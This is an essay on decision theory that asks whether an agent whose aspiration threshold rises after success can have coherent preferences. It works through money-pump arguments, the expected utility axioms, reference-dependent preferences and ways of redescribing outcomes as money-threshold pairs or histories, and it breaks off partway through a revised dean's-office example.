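# Can a Moving Aspiration Threshold Be a Coherent Preference over Histories?

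## Moving thresholds, expected utility and the money pump

Expected utility theory, decision theory's standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, assumes that an agent has one fixed ranking of possible outcomes. Many agents instead treat some level of result as good enough (an aspiration threshold) and shift that level as results come in. For example, a saver who wanted 50 and now has it begins to want 100. Whether such an agent can still have coherent preferences depends largely on how finely one describes its options.

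The case against a moving threshold is that it can make the agent lose money and get nothing in return. A trader offers a series of swaps, and the agent gladly accepts each one but ends up with what it started with, minus the fees. Economists and philosophers call such a series a money pump, and some of them think that being vulnerable to one proves something is wrong with the agent's preferences.

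### Outcomes, prospects and four axioms

An outcome is a description of how things turn out. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a high bar for it: a final outcome has to capture everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes. A ticket that pays 120 on heads and nothing on tails is a prospect, and so is 60 in the hand, which is a sure prospect because all the probability sits on one outcome. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a prospect is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities p:

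EU(X) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) is greater than EU(Y), and is indifferent when the two are equal.

*Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) traces the idea to an eighteenth-century puzzle. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul 2ⁿ ducats if that happens on toss n. The expected payment is infinite, yet Paul would presumably sell his place in the game for a finite sum. Daniel Bernoulli concluded that people weigh the utility of money, and that each further ducat adds less utility than the one before.

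In the twentieth century, theorists showed how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences instead of assuming them. If the agent's preferences among prospects with finitely many possible outcomes satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the prospects as the agent does. Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Gustafsson illustrates a violation of each axiom.

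- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who can rank caring for his mother neither above, nor below, nor level with fighting for his country violates it.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as well as Y, and Y at least as well as Z, likes X at least as well as Z. A coffee drinker violates it who prefers one lump of sugar to two and two to three, because he cannot taste the difference and wants less sugar, but prefers three to one, because that difference he can taste.
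- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both X and Y leaves the preference between them as it was. Someone violates it who takes $1 million for sure over an even chance of $3 million, yet takes a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y and some other is bad enough to lose to it. Someone who likes two candy bars better than one, and one better than sudden death, violates it by refusing every risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

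These conditions restrict little beyond the pattern of preferences. As O'Donoghue and Sprenger point out, the theory allows a utility function of any shape and does not specify what the outcomes are. By convention, economists nearly always take the outcome to be the agent's final wealth or final consumption, partly because one utility function then serves for insurance, investment and gambling alike. Both freedoms matter for thresholds, because under the axioms a utility function can jump at 50 and an outcome can include more than a sum of money.

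### Satisficing and reference points

The classic source for the idea of choosing by a "good enough" standard is Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory at the time assumed an agent who could attach a definite pay-off to every possible result, rank them all and calculate the best option. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. He simplified by letting the pay-off take just two values, 1 for a satisfactory result and 0 for an unsatisfactory one, with the boundary at what psychologists called the aspiration level. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* describes a shopper who sets an aspiration level, looks at one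 product after another, and buys when something reaches it.

Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both prices are satisfactory. One of his answers is that offers may come one at a time. If the seller must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, he only needs to know whether it meets his price. Another answer is that the two-valued pay-off may be a serviceable approximation to a smoother utility function that rises steeply and then flattens out. When offers are successive, Simon has the seller compare each one with the acceptance price he "had determined upon at that time". This allows the price to change, and Simon goes on to ask what a rational process for setting it would be.

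A moving threshold, unlike a fixed one, depends on the agent's past results or current holdings. Both are kinds of reference point, a level against which an agent counts results as gains or losses. Most of the economic literature on reference points concerns loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size.

Formal models add a second argument to the utility function. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, writes v(x|r) for the utility of x to someone whose reference point is r. Economists cannot observe r directly, so to make predictions they have to assume a rule that determines it. Freeman proves that if both the reference points and the utilities are free, the model fits any pattern of choice, because we can set the reference point in each situation to whatever the person chose and assign every other option a lower utility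 relative to that point. An example with a moving threshold therefore has to state in advance when the threshold moves.

Reference points can shift quickly. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, describe an experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave coffee mugs to one group of people and chocolate bars to another, then offered everyone a swap a few minutes later. People tended strongly to keep what they had, even though chance had decided who got what. Munro and Sugden suspect a kind of short-sightedness, since the owner of a mug prefers it to the chocolate but would almost immediately prefer the chocolate if he took it.

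### How a money pump works

In Gustafsson's version of the oldest example, set in a dean's office in 1955, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because the title is better and the pay only slightly lower, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap of contracts. After three swaps, the candidate has his first offer back and has paid $60.

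In general terms, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, trades it for C, then trades C for B. Finally, the trader offers to swap B for A⁻, which is A with a little less money. If the agent prefers A to B, it should be willing to give up some small sum to have A instead, so it accepts and ends up paying for A, which it could have kept for free.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey, whom Simon also thanks in his article of the same year. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips coined the name "money pump" ten years later. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, reads the 1955 example as the first appearance of the argument that cyclic preferences expose a person to manipulation. Gustafsson is less sure, and thinks its inventors may only have wanted to show that a person with such preferences would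 regret choosing any of the three options.

The candidate chooses myopically, judging each offer as if it were the only choice he will ever make. An agent that looks ahead, or that makes a plan and keeps to it, can avoid some money pumps, but in the simple form of the argument, the agent does neither.

The candidate's preferences stay the same throughout the swaps. Munro and Sugden show that a shifting reference point can also lead someone through a cycle of trades. They use a special case of a theory by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a person adds up the gains and losses in each good, measured from present holdings. Their example has three bundles of two goods, x = (1, 3), y = (2, 2) and z = (3, 1). Someone who trades x for y gains one unit of the first good, worth 12 to him, and loses one unit of the second, worth −10. The total is +2, so he trades. His reference point is now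 y, and trading for z involves the same gain and loss, so he trades again. Going from z back to x means losing two units of the first good, worth −14, and gaining two of the second, worth +17. The total is +3, so he makes that trade too.

Two separate gains of one unit counted for 24, but losing both units at once counts for only −14, because each further unit of loss adds little to the pain. With a small fee at every step, this person is a money pump too. Munro and Sugden think a theory should exclude such people, so they add the condition that no series of willing exchanges, each judged from what the person holds at the time, may lead from x to some y from which the person would strictly prefer to go back to x.

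### An agent with a moving threshold

The following example is an invention for the present discussion and comes from no published source. There are two prospects. S pays 60 for certain. L pays 120 or 0 with equal chance, so its expected payment is also 60. The agent has a threshold t and values a prospect X at the probability of meeting it, plus a small amount for money:

V(X) = Pr(X ≥ t) + 0.001 × (expected money in X)

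This is the expected value of Simon's pay-off of 1 or 0, plus 0.001 for each unit of expected money. The agent begins with L and a threshold of 50, chooses myopically, and pays 1 for each swap. Once it has secured a sum of at least 50, it raises its threshold to 100.

At a threshold of 50, the gamble L has an even chance of being good enough, so its value is 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56. The trader offers S, which pays a certain 59 after the fee. That is good enough, so its value is 1 + 0.059 = 1.059, and the agent swaps. Now that the agent has secured 59, its threshold rises to 100. A certain 59 is below the new threshold, so its value falls to 0.059. The trader then offers L back. After both fees L pays 118 or −2, which still gives an even chance of clearing 100, so its value is 0.5 + 0.058 = 0.558 and the agent swaps again.

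| Offer | Threshold | Value of what the agent holds | Value of what the trader offers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S for L | 50 | L: 0.560 | 59 for certain: 1.059 | swaps |
| L for S, threshold raised | 100 | 59 for certain: 0.059 | L minus 2: 0.558 | swaps |
| L for S, threshold still 50 | 50 | 59 for certain: 1.059 | L minus 2: 0.558 | refuses |

The agent started with L and ends with L minus 2, so however the gamble comes out, it is 2 poorer than if it had turned down both offers. This is a loss by the agent's own standard, since it values L at 0.560 and L minus 2 at 0.558 whether its threshold is 50 or 100. As Gustafsson remarks, money has no special connection with rationality, and giving it away is not irrational if one does not care about having more. The agent therefore needs to give money some small weight, here 0.001 per unit. Without that weight, it would value L and L minus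 2 equally and would not mind losing the 2.

The last row of the table shows the same agent with its threshold fixed at 50. It pays 1 to exchange L for S, which it prefers, and then stops. With the threshold fixed at 100, it would have kept L. In general, even a sharp threshold exposes the agent to this money pump only if it moves between offers. For any fixed t, the agent's valuation is the expectation of a utility function on money that rises by 0.001 per unit and jumps by 1 at t, so its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Every swap it accepts gives it something it values more by that function. A series of swaps therefore can't end at L minus some fees, because the agent would have to value that above L, and less money is always worse.

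As their reference points moved, the people with the mugs became reluctant to give up what they had. Munro and Sugden argue that such reluctance tends to prevent cycles, and they knew of no evidence of cycles of the sort their three bundles produce. They call giving up one thing for another and immediately wanting the first one back "the exact opposite" of what experiments like Knetsch's find. Unlike the people with the mugs, the agent in this example has ambitions that grow with success, so success makes its present holding look inadequate. The example therefore does not model attachment to possessions.

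### Why the loss counts against the agent

The agent loses only two units, but Gustafsson, following Frederic Schick, holds that the amount doesn't matter. Any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough. The trader could also have charged more. The agent would have paid up to 10 for the first swap, since 50 for certain still meets its threshold, and another 10 for the second.

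Whether the pump can run again depends on what the threshold does next. The online essay *Money pumping* observes that someone who restores the exact starting situation can repeat the trades until the money runs out or the victim's preferences change. If the threshold stays at 100, the pump stops, because the agent will not give up its gamble for a certain 57. If the threshold drops back to 50 whenever the agent is left holding a gamble, the trader can go through the cycle five times and collect 10. After that, S would bring in only 49, so the agent declines.

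The argument is against the whole structure of the agent's preferences, not any single swap, since each swap was sensible given the threshold at the time. But if outcomes are sums of money, as economists usually suppose, and the choices all express one preference, then the agent prefers 59 for certain to L, L to L minus 2, and L minus 2 to 59 for certain. This cycle, like the candidate's in the dean's office, violates transitivity.

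A defender might object that the agent has changed its mind and has no cyclic preference. It had one coherent preference while its threshold was 50 and has a different one now that the threshold is 100. Gustafsson does hold preferences constant throughout his money pumps. Several critics have objected that agents must be free to revise their preferences, and he grants that doing so need not be irrational. He replies that an agent that has to drop its preferences to escape a pump has conceded the argument against them. In the example, however, the change of preference allows the trader to exploit the agent. Calling it a change of mind does little to defend the agent, because the first swap raised the threshold by a rule the trader could know beforehand, and the loss follows as reliably as it does from a fixed cycle. Munro and Sugden treat moving reference points similarly when they ask for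 consistency across reference points as well as at each one. That seems the right standard for a threshold that moves by rule.

A more promising reply is that 59 for an agent that wants 50 is a different outcome from 59 for an agent that wants 100, and that the cycle comes from calling both "59". Once an outcome includes the threshold in force, or the history that produced it, a single utility function can cover both swaps, and the agent's choices can satisfy all four axioms.

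## Writing the threshold into the outcome

The agent with the moving threshold appears to need two utility functions, one for when it wants 50 and another for when it wants 100. Let v(x|a) be the utility of receiving x when the threshold is a. In the running example:

v(x|a) = 1 + 0.001x if x ≥ a

v(x|a) = 0.001x if x < a

To redescribe the agent's options, we stop treating the threshold as a label on the function and make it part of the outcome. An outcome is now a pair (x, a), a sum of money together with the threshold in force when the agent receives it, and one function covers every pair:

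u(x, a) = v(x|a)

A prospect becomes a probability distribution over pairs (x, a), and its value is Σ p(x, a) · u(x, a). Any preference that ranks prospects by such an expected value satisfies all four axioms.

This removes the cycle. The four prospects that the agent compared in its two swaps now have a single order, from best to worst: 59 for certain with a threshold of 50 (1.059), L with a threshold of 50 (0.560), L minus 2 with a threshold of 100 (0.558), and 59 for certain with a threshold of 100 (0.059). The cycle needed 59 to be both better than L and worse than L minus 2. In the new order, the 59 that ranks above L and the 59 that ranks below L minus 2 are different prospects because they have different thresholds.

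The step from v to u involves an assumption that is easy to miss. The agent's choices at a threshold of 50 determine v(x|50) only up to its zero and unit, and the same holds at 100. We could therefore use any function of the form

u(x, a) = k(a) · v(x|a) + m(a), with k(a) > 0

without changing a single choice between prospects that share a threshold. The example sets k to 1 and m to 0 throughout. This means that meeting a high standard is worth no more than meeting a low one, and that the agent doesn't care how high its standards are. Another agent might care. If having the higher threshold were worth an extra 0.003, L minus 2 at 100 would score 0.561 and beat L at 50. Such an agent values being more ambitious at three units of money, so it would happily pay two for it.

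### Final wealth or changes in wealth

In 2000, Matthew Rabin published a criticism of expected utility theory. He argued that if people turn down a small bet at slightly favourable odds however rich they are, the theory implies that they would treat large bets in an absurd way. Economists then argued at length about how much freedom the axioms leave in describing outcomes.

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, consider someone who, whatever her wealth, refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110. Suppose that her utility depends on final wealth, and that each further unit of wealth adds no more utility than the one before. Her refusal implies that gaining 110 would add no more utility than losing 100 would take away. The marginal utility of money at 110 above her present wealth is therefore at most 10/11 of what it is at 100 below. Because this holds at every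 level of wealth, each additional 210 units reduces marginal utility to at most 10/11 of its previous value. Summing the resulting geometric series shows that no gain, however large, can add more than 11 × 210 times the utility of one more unit now. In the other direction, marginal utility grows by at least a tenth for every 210 units lost, so a loss of 1,680, or eight such steps, takes away more utility than any gain can add. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 or winning a billion.

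Rabin and Richard Thaler took this kind of result to show that expected utility theory is implausible. Cox and Sadiraj reply that it depends on treating outcomes as amounts of final wealth, which the axioms do not require. If outcomes are changes in wealth, refusing the small bet at every level of wealth places only one restriction on the utility function. In their example, a change of y is worth y^0.9 if y is at least 1, and 0.9y + 0.1 if it is less. Someone with this function will risk losing 100 on a fair coin only for a chance to gain about 149 or more, so she refuses the small bet, but she will risk 1,680 on the coin for a chance to gain 3,412.

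Rubinstein makes the same reply in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*: "Nothing in the vNM axioms dictates use of final wealth levels". Here vNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who published the axioms in the 1940s. Kahneman and Tversky had already noted in 1979 that the axioms are not tied to one reading of outcomes, as Werner and Zank (2018) point out in *A Revealed Reference Point for Prospect Theory*.

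Cox and Sadiraj's third model is the closest precedent for u(x, a). A utility function defined only on changes in wealth cannot explain why rich and poor people treat the same bet differently, so they define utility on ordered pairs of initial wealth and income, without simply adding the two. An agent with their example of such a function also refuses the small bet at every initial wealth above 100 and accepts the large one. Replacing initial wealth with the threshold gives the redescription.

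Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin’s calibration theorem*, objects to this kind of move. He too writes utility as a function of two variables, but he argues that initial wealth and a reference point play different roles. Initial wealth is a fixed fact about the agent, and leaving it out of the notation only rescales the outcomes. A reference point changes from one choice to the next, so the agent may treat the same final wealth differently each time. In ordinary expected utility theory, people who always prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average have a utility curve that flattens out as wealth grows. Wakker shows that someone who takes whatever sure sum is on offer as her reference point, and feels losses more keenly than gains, will avoid all such gambles even if her utility curve gets steeper as gains grow.

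Wakker considers this an irrational break with expected utility theory. He accepts that a mathematician could define outcomes by whether the money is in the left hand or the right. But he says economists have no use for a currency that changes between odd and even minutes, just as ornithologists have no use for "blite" ravens, which were black until five minutes ago and have been white ever since.

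Wakker's comparisons are with differences that nobody cares about, but an agent may well care whether it has met its own standard. His view is better supported by the evidence he cites that reference dependence shrinks when people learn more about a choice or have the options properly explained. That evidence is a reason to doubt the rationality of someone whose threshold depends on how the options look, but a much weaker reason to doubt the rationality of an agent that understands everything about its situation and still wants 100. Wakker objects to calling such an agent rational, not to the mathematics of u(x, a).

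He is right that expected utility fails if the reference point moves and the outcomes remain sums of money. In *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim 2019), a person's utility function depends on the safest option available, and the safer that option is, the more she avoids risk. She obeys expected utility theory while the safest option stays the same, but when it changes she can violate both the independence axiom and the condition that an option chosen from a large menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. In Lim's model, imposing either condition in full restores the other.

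A collection of preferences, one for each reference point, also leaves some behaviour undecided. Rubinstein imagines someone with a wealth of 1,000 who refuses an even chance of losing 10 or winning 11. With no wealth, the same person would prefer an even chance of 990 or 1,011 to a certain 1,000. Suppose he starts with nothing, receives 1,000 and then has a last chance to decline the small bet. His two preferences conflict, and nothing in the collection determines which one he acts on. A threshold agent facing a series of offers is in the same position. A single utility function determines what it should do, but only once we have decided what an outcome includes besides money.

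### Three descriptions and what they recommend

There are at least three ways to include the threshold in the outcome, and they differ on which choice is best. To compare them, suppose the agent knows in advance that the trader will make both offers and how its own threshold will move. The agent can keep L, swap once and stop, or swap twice.

The simplest description is the end-point description, which defines an outcome as the final sum of money and the threshold in force at the end. If the agent keeps L, it has an even chance of 120 with a threshold of 50, worth 0.560. If it swaps once, it has 59 and a threshold of 100, worth 0.059. If it swaps twice, it has an even chance of 118 or −2 with a threshold of 100, worth 0.558. Keeping L has the highest value, so an agent with this utility function refuses to trade.

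A path description also includes how well the agent's holdings met its threshold along the way. Suppose there are two periods, one between the trader's offers and one after them, and the threshold rises at the end of the first period if the agent then holds a sure 50 or more. The agent scores 1 for each period in which its holding meets the current threshold, plus 0.001 for each unit of money it has at the end. The gamble L meets a threshold if its eventual payout does.

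If the agent keeps L, heads gives 1 + 1 + 0.12 = 2.12 and tails gives 0, for an average of 1.060. If it swaps twice, it holds a sure 59 in the first period, which meets the threshold of 50. Heads then gives 1 + 1 + 0.118 = 2.118 and tails gives 1 + 0 − 0.002 = 0.998, for an average of 1.558, so the agent now wants to make the round trip. It would pay up to 20 in fees, since two payments of 10 still leave it a sure 50 in the first period and a possible 100 in the second. The fees buy it a period of certain success, and whether the trader who collects them is exploiting the agent is a separate question.

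The result depends on how long success lasts. If the threshold rose at the moment the agent acquired the 59, the first period would score nothing. The round trip would then be worth only 0.558, and the agent would keep L.

A policy description assigns utility to whole histories according to whether the agent's behavior in them matches its actual behavior. The myopic agent swaps twice, so the history in which it swaps twice gets 1 and every other history gets 0. If it had kept L, we would have given the 1 to that history instead.

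| What the agent does | Money at the end | Threshold at the end | End-point | Path | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps L | 120 or 0 | 50 | 0.560 | 1.060 | 0 |
| Swaps once | 59 | 100 | 0.059 | 1.059 | 0 |
| Swaps twice | 118 or −2 | 100 | 0.558 | 1.558 | 1 |

All three columns are expected utilities, so an agent that maximises any of them satisfies the axioms. Only the policy column is certain to match the myopic agent's choices, because we filled it in after seeing them. It therefore can't guide a choice. We could also fill it in for any behaviour, so one could object that redescription makes the axioms empty.

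The end-point description gives the myopic agent coherent preferences over final money and final threshold, but it also shows that the agent acts against them. When the agent made its first swap, it valued 59 at 1.059, which is the right value with a threshold of 50. It chose the best outcome on the list but got the worst, because its own rule raises the threshold to 100 when it holds 59. It can therefore never end up with 59 and a threshold of 50.

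The path description fits the two swaps better, but it agrees with the myopic agent only by luck. Suppose the trader offers S for L and will not return. The myopic agent still accepts, because it compares 1.059 with 0.560. An agent with the path utility counts one period of success followed by one of failure, worth 1.059 in total, against 1.060 for keeping L. It refuses, though only because of the fee. So a coherent utility function over results and thresholds may exist and still not recommend what the myopic agent does. The defender has to say which function the agent has and check it against other choices.

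### Habits and foresight

In some economic models, a consumer's utility depends on her past in much this way. Munro and Sugden distinguish two meanings of "reference point", the goods a person owns and the goods she is used to consuming. Someone who buys a newspaper every morning arrives at the news-stand without one, so her reference point is no newspaper in the first sense and one newspaper in the second. If the reference point is customary consumption, their model has the same formal structure as models of habit formation, which economists have studied since articles by Robert Pollak in 1970 and Christian von Weizsäcker in 1971. For example, smoking today makes a person need nicotine tomorrow, and listening to music today may help her enjoy it more tomorrow.

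In such models, utility is defined over pairs of current consumption and a standard set by the consumer's earlier consumption. Nobody thinks this is incoherent. But consumers with the same utility function may behave very differently depending on whether they anticipate the next standard.

In an invented example, a consumer has 100 to spend over two days. Each day, her satisfaction is the square root of the amount by which her spending exceeds her habit. The habit is 0 on the first day and half of her first-day spending on the second. If she does not foresee this change in her habit, she divides the money evenly. She gets √50, or about 7.07, on the first day. On the second, her spending exceeds her habit of 25 by only 25, which gives her 5, for a total of about 12.07. If she does foresee the change, she spends about 26.7 on the first day and 73.3 on the second, when she exceeds her habit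 of 13.3 by 60, and her total rises to about 12.91. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and she spends differently only because her forecast of her habit is wrong in the first.

Munro and Sugden assume that their traders do not foresee how a trade will change their reference points. There is some evidence for this, since a 1995 study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler found signs that people fail to predict how their preferences will change once their holdings do. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, go to the other extreme. In their model, a person's reference point is her own recent expectations, and these have to be rational, so they must match what she will find it best to do given that she holds them. Her feelings about gains and losses affect her choices only under uncertainty. When there is none, she maximises her utility from consumption,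 as if she had no reference point.

The threshold agent with end-point preferences can protect itself by looking ahead. It knows that once it holds 59, it will want L back and will pay for it. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to 0.558, while refusing gives 0.560, so it refuses.

Foresight works so well here because the agent's preferences over outcomes stay the same even though its threshold moves. Both before and after the first swap, the agent ranks L at 50 above L minus 2 at 100, and both above 59 at 100. By contrast, Rubinstein describes Adam, who cares only about today and tomorrow and likes to put off a pleasure by a day. Whenever Adam is about to eat an apple, Eve offers him an additional one tomorrow if he gives it up today. Without foresight, he accepts each time and never eats.

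Adam then learns to predict his own future choices. The snake tells him that he may pick one free apple every day, but advises him to do so only after an odd number of days in a row without one. Adam never finds a reason to depart from this plan, given that he expects to follow it afterwards, so he eats an apple every second day when he could have had one daily. What he wants for a given day depends on when he is asked, and knowing this does not remove the conflict. By contrast, the threshold agent, once we have redescribed its outcomes, needs only a correct forecast of its threshold.

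### Axioms for shifting reference points

Several theorists have stated what preferences must be like for a utility function with a reference point in it to represent them. Sugden (2003), in *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility*, gives axioms for preferences that depend on both final outcomes and a reference point, which may itself be uncertain. Bleichrodt (2009), in *Reference-dependent expected utility with incomplete preferences*, allows the reference point to shift from one decision to another. He represents an option f as a list of outcomes, one for each state the world may turn out to be in. Judged from a reference option r, its value is

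Σ p(j) · U(f(j), r(j))

where p(j) is the probability of state j. The function U is the same for every reference point. It rises with the outcome and falls as the reference outcome rises, much as a given result is worth less to someone with a higher aspiration.

Most of Bleichrodt's axioms govern choices made from a single reference point, but two link different reference points. One requires that raising the reference outcome in a state makes it harder for other options to match the reference. The other applies when two equally good options share an outcome with the reference option in some state. If we replace that outcome with the same new outcome in all three, the two options must remain equally good.

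Bleichrodt gives up completeness, and explains why in *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set* (Bleichrodt, 2006). A patient's present treatment will add 10 years to his life if he has disease A and 15 if he has disease B. One new treatment would add 8 years for A or 12 for B, and another would add 10 for A or 9 for B. If he can always stay on the present treatment, which is his reference point, he will never choose either of the new ones. His choices then can't show which of the two he prefers, so Bleichrodt assumes that the patient has no preference between them from that reference point.

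U has two arguments, like u(x, a), but it only compares options for someone with a given reference point. Bleichrodt sets U(r, r) to 0 for every r, so whatever a person is used to scores 0. U doesn't show whether she would rather have 60 and be used to 60, or have 120 and be used to 120. The redescription requires such comparisons because the agent has to weigh L at a threshold of 50 against L minus 2 at a threshold of 100.

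Bleichrodt's axioms do not rule out money pumps either. Take three equally likely states and three options that pay (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). Suppose a person values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −1.2√x, which his axioms allow. If she holds the first option and considers the second, she sees a gain of 1 in two states and a loss of 2 in the third. The gains are worth 2 together and the loss about −1.70, so she swaps. Once she is used to the second option, she prefers the third for the same reason, and once she is used to the third, she prefers the first. She would pay a small fee for each swap, even though every option offers the same equal chances of 1, 2 or 3.

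Munro and Sugden exclude such cycles with their condition on series of willing exchanges. They also show, with a formula, that preferences can move with the reference point and still satisfy it. If x and r are bundles of several goods, the utility of x to someone used to r is

u(x, r) = A(r) · [Σ γ(i) · r(i)^(ρ−β) · x(i)^β]^(1/β)

The weights γ(i) add up to 1, and ρ is less than 1 and at least as great as β. If ρ is greater than β, being used to a good makes a person value it more in comparison with other goods. Munro and Sugden choose the scaling factor A(r) so that the utility of x to someone who is already used to x comes out as

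ν(x) = [Σ γ(i) · x(i)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

They call this long-run utility. The formula ensures that a person who willingly trades one bundle for another never lowers her long-run utility, and that she raises it if she strictly prefers the new bundle. She can't trade in a circle and end up worse off, because her long-run utility would have to fall at some point. Munro and Sugden also prove that, under their general conditions, a trader who keeps taking a reasonable share of the gains available to her in a fixed market will approach the set of bundles that are best when each is judged with itself as the reference point, even if she foresees nothing.

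Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, examines a condition meant to rule out regret, in which someone chooses one of two prospects, adopts it as her reference point, and then wishes she had chosen the other. The threshold agent does something very similar when it gives up L for 59 and then wants L back. Sagi finds that a surprising number of theories violate the condition, including the later version of Tversky and Kahneman's theory. Any theory also violates it if its indifference curves are smooth and some small change is always an improvement. Munro and Sugden's formula has both features, so a consumer who fits it can regret a choice, although nobody can use her as a money pump. Some reference-dependent preferences do satisfy Sagi's condition.

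The end-point scores in the table correspond to long-run utility for the threshold agent, since they measure each holding against the threshold the agent has once it is used to that holding. Keeping L scores 0.560, and the first swap lowers the score to 0.059. Munro and Sugden's consumers never make a trade like that, however short-sighted they are. A threshold agent with end-point preferences can avoid it only by anticipating the higher threshold.

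## When a money pump still counts against the agent

The agent with the moving threshold can have a single utility function over money and thresholds and still pay two units for nothing. But a traveller also pays to leave home and again to return, and we don't consider his preferences irrational for that reason. We need the premises of the money-pump argument to tell the two cases apart.

### The premises

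Gustafsson bases his money-pump arguments on a requirement of rationality that he calls the Principle of Unexploitability. Applied to the threshold agent, it gives the following argument:

1. The agent could have kept L by turning down every offer, and it ends with L minus 2.
2. It prefers L to L minus 2.
3. It knew from the start what offers it would face.
4. A rational agent doesn't knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free.

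So the agent acted irrationally. To conclude that its preferences are also at fault, Gustafsson adds the premise that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. He thinks being rational shouldn't depend on luck, so it is no defence that few people ever meet such a trader.

The premise about knowledge is there because losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily mean you are irrational. If the trader knew that the threshold was about to rise and the agent did not, the loss would show only that the agent was ignorant. However, a myopic agent may know every offer and its own rule and still lose.

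The argument also requires L minus 2 to be a souring of L. Gustafsson calls one prospect a souring of another if it is certainly worse in some dimension the agent cares about and otherwise the same. He also requires final outcomes to capture everything the agent cares about, so we can't tell from a list of payments alone whether the agent has ended up with a souring. If the agent also gained something it values along the way, the list is incomplete and the argument fails at the first premise.

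*Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online discussion, repeatedly runs into this difficulty. One participant joked that toll roads are money pumps, because drivers pay to go one way and then pay again to return to where they started. Another suggested casinos, but others answered that gamblers may be paying for the gambling itself. Someone pointed out that we can explain away any pump by claiming that the victim enjoys it. One participant gave a good reply, which was that the victim of a real pump ends up with strictly less than it had, including anything intangible. The argument therefore depends on a true account of what the agent values.

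The premise that a defender of the threshold agent denies depends on how she describes its outcomes. With the path description, she denies that the agent ended with only L minus some money, because it also had a period in which it was certain to meet its threshold. It would not have had that period if it had kept L.

The end-point description helps the defender less. It includes the higher threshold as well as the lost money, but unless the agent values a higher threshold for its own sake, the money is the only change it cares about. The defender then has to admit that the agent is worse off by its own standards, and she can only blame the loss on how the agent chooses.

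Someone using the policy description can say that the agent prefers whatever it ended up with, but their only evidence for this is what the agent did.

### Paying for the round trip in advance

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger. He has paid to fly to Paris and back, so he is where he started, minus two fares. The passenger isn't worried, because he wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home.

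He would also have bought a return ticket. Before leaving, he knew what the whole trip would cost and thought it was worth the money. We can ask the same of the threshold agent. Before any trade, would it pay 2 to swap L for S, hold S for one period and then get L back?

An agent with the path utility would accept the package of two swaps, which is worth 1.558 to it, compared with 1.060 for keeping L. The myopic agent would refuse the package because it considers only the money it will end up with and its present threshold, and by that measure L minus 2 is slightly worse than L. But it would accept both swaps if the trader offered them separately.

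Asking again after the threshold has risen makes no difference, because no threshold would make the package attractive. Subtracting 2 from both possible payments can't make the agent more likely to meet any threshold, and it always reduces the value of the expected money by 0.002. The agent loses by both of its standards and would lose by any other standard it might adopt.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls a strategy dominated if another feasible strategy does better whatever happens. If only money counts, keeping L dominates making both swaps, but staying at home also dominates a trip to Paris. The traveller can justify the trip because he cares about Paris, whereas the myopic agent cares about nothing that the two swaps provide.

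The test can separate people whose behaviour looks alike. One participant in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* describes his mother, who occasionally takes $40 to a casino and plays the slot machines a nickel at a time. She comes out ahead about one time in four and regards her losses on the other trips as the price of a pleasant outing. She would presumably pay that price in advance. Another participant mentions gamblers who want to quit but can't. Such a gambler might well refuse the same outing if it were offered beforehand at its expected cost.

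The discussion also suggests a second test, since someone who pays for an intangible benefit will look for a cheaper way to get it. If another trader offers the same package for 1, the path agent should take that offer instead. The myopic agent would refuse it too, because L minus 1 is worth 0.559, and would be indifferent if the package were free.

It is mathematically possible for the agent to dislike packages but enjoy a series of separate deals. But anyone who defends the agent this way would need some reason, apart from the choices they are trying to explain, to think that the agent cares about the difference.

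### Foresight

The myopic agent doesn't consider where the first swap will lead, so it accepts each swap in a series that it would refuse as a whole. An agent with foresight can use backward induction. It works out what it would choose at the last offer, takes that choice as given, and reasons back to the first offer.

The candidate in the dean's office can escape the original pump by looking ahead. He sees that if he accepts the associate professorship, he will go on to pay for the full professorship he started with. He would rather have the assistant professorship than that, so he takes the assistant professorship and stops trading.

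Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. Set in the dean's office, his new version lets the candidate end the meeting at once by paying $20 to keep his full professorship. If he refuses, the dean offers him the associate professorship. If he refuses that too, he can swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship.

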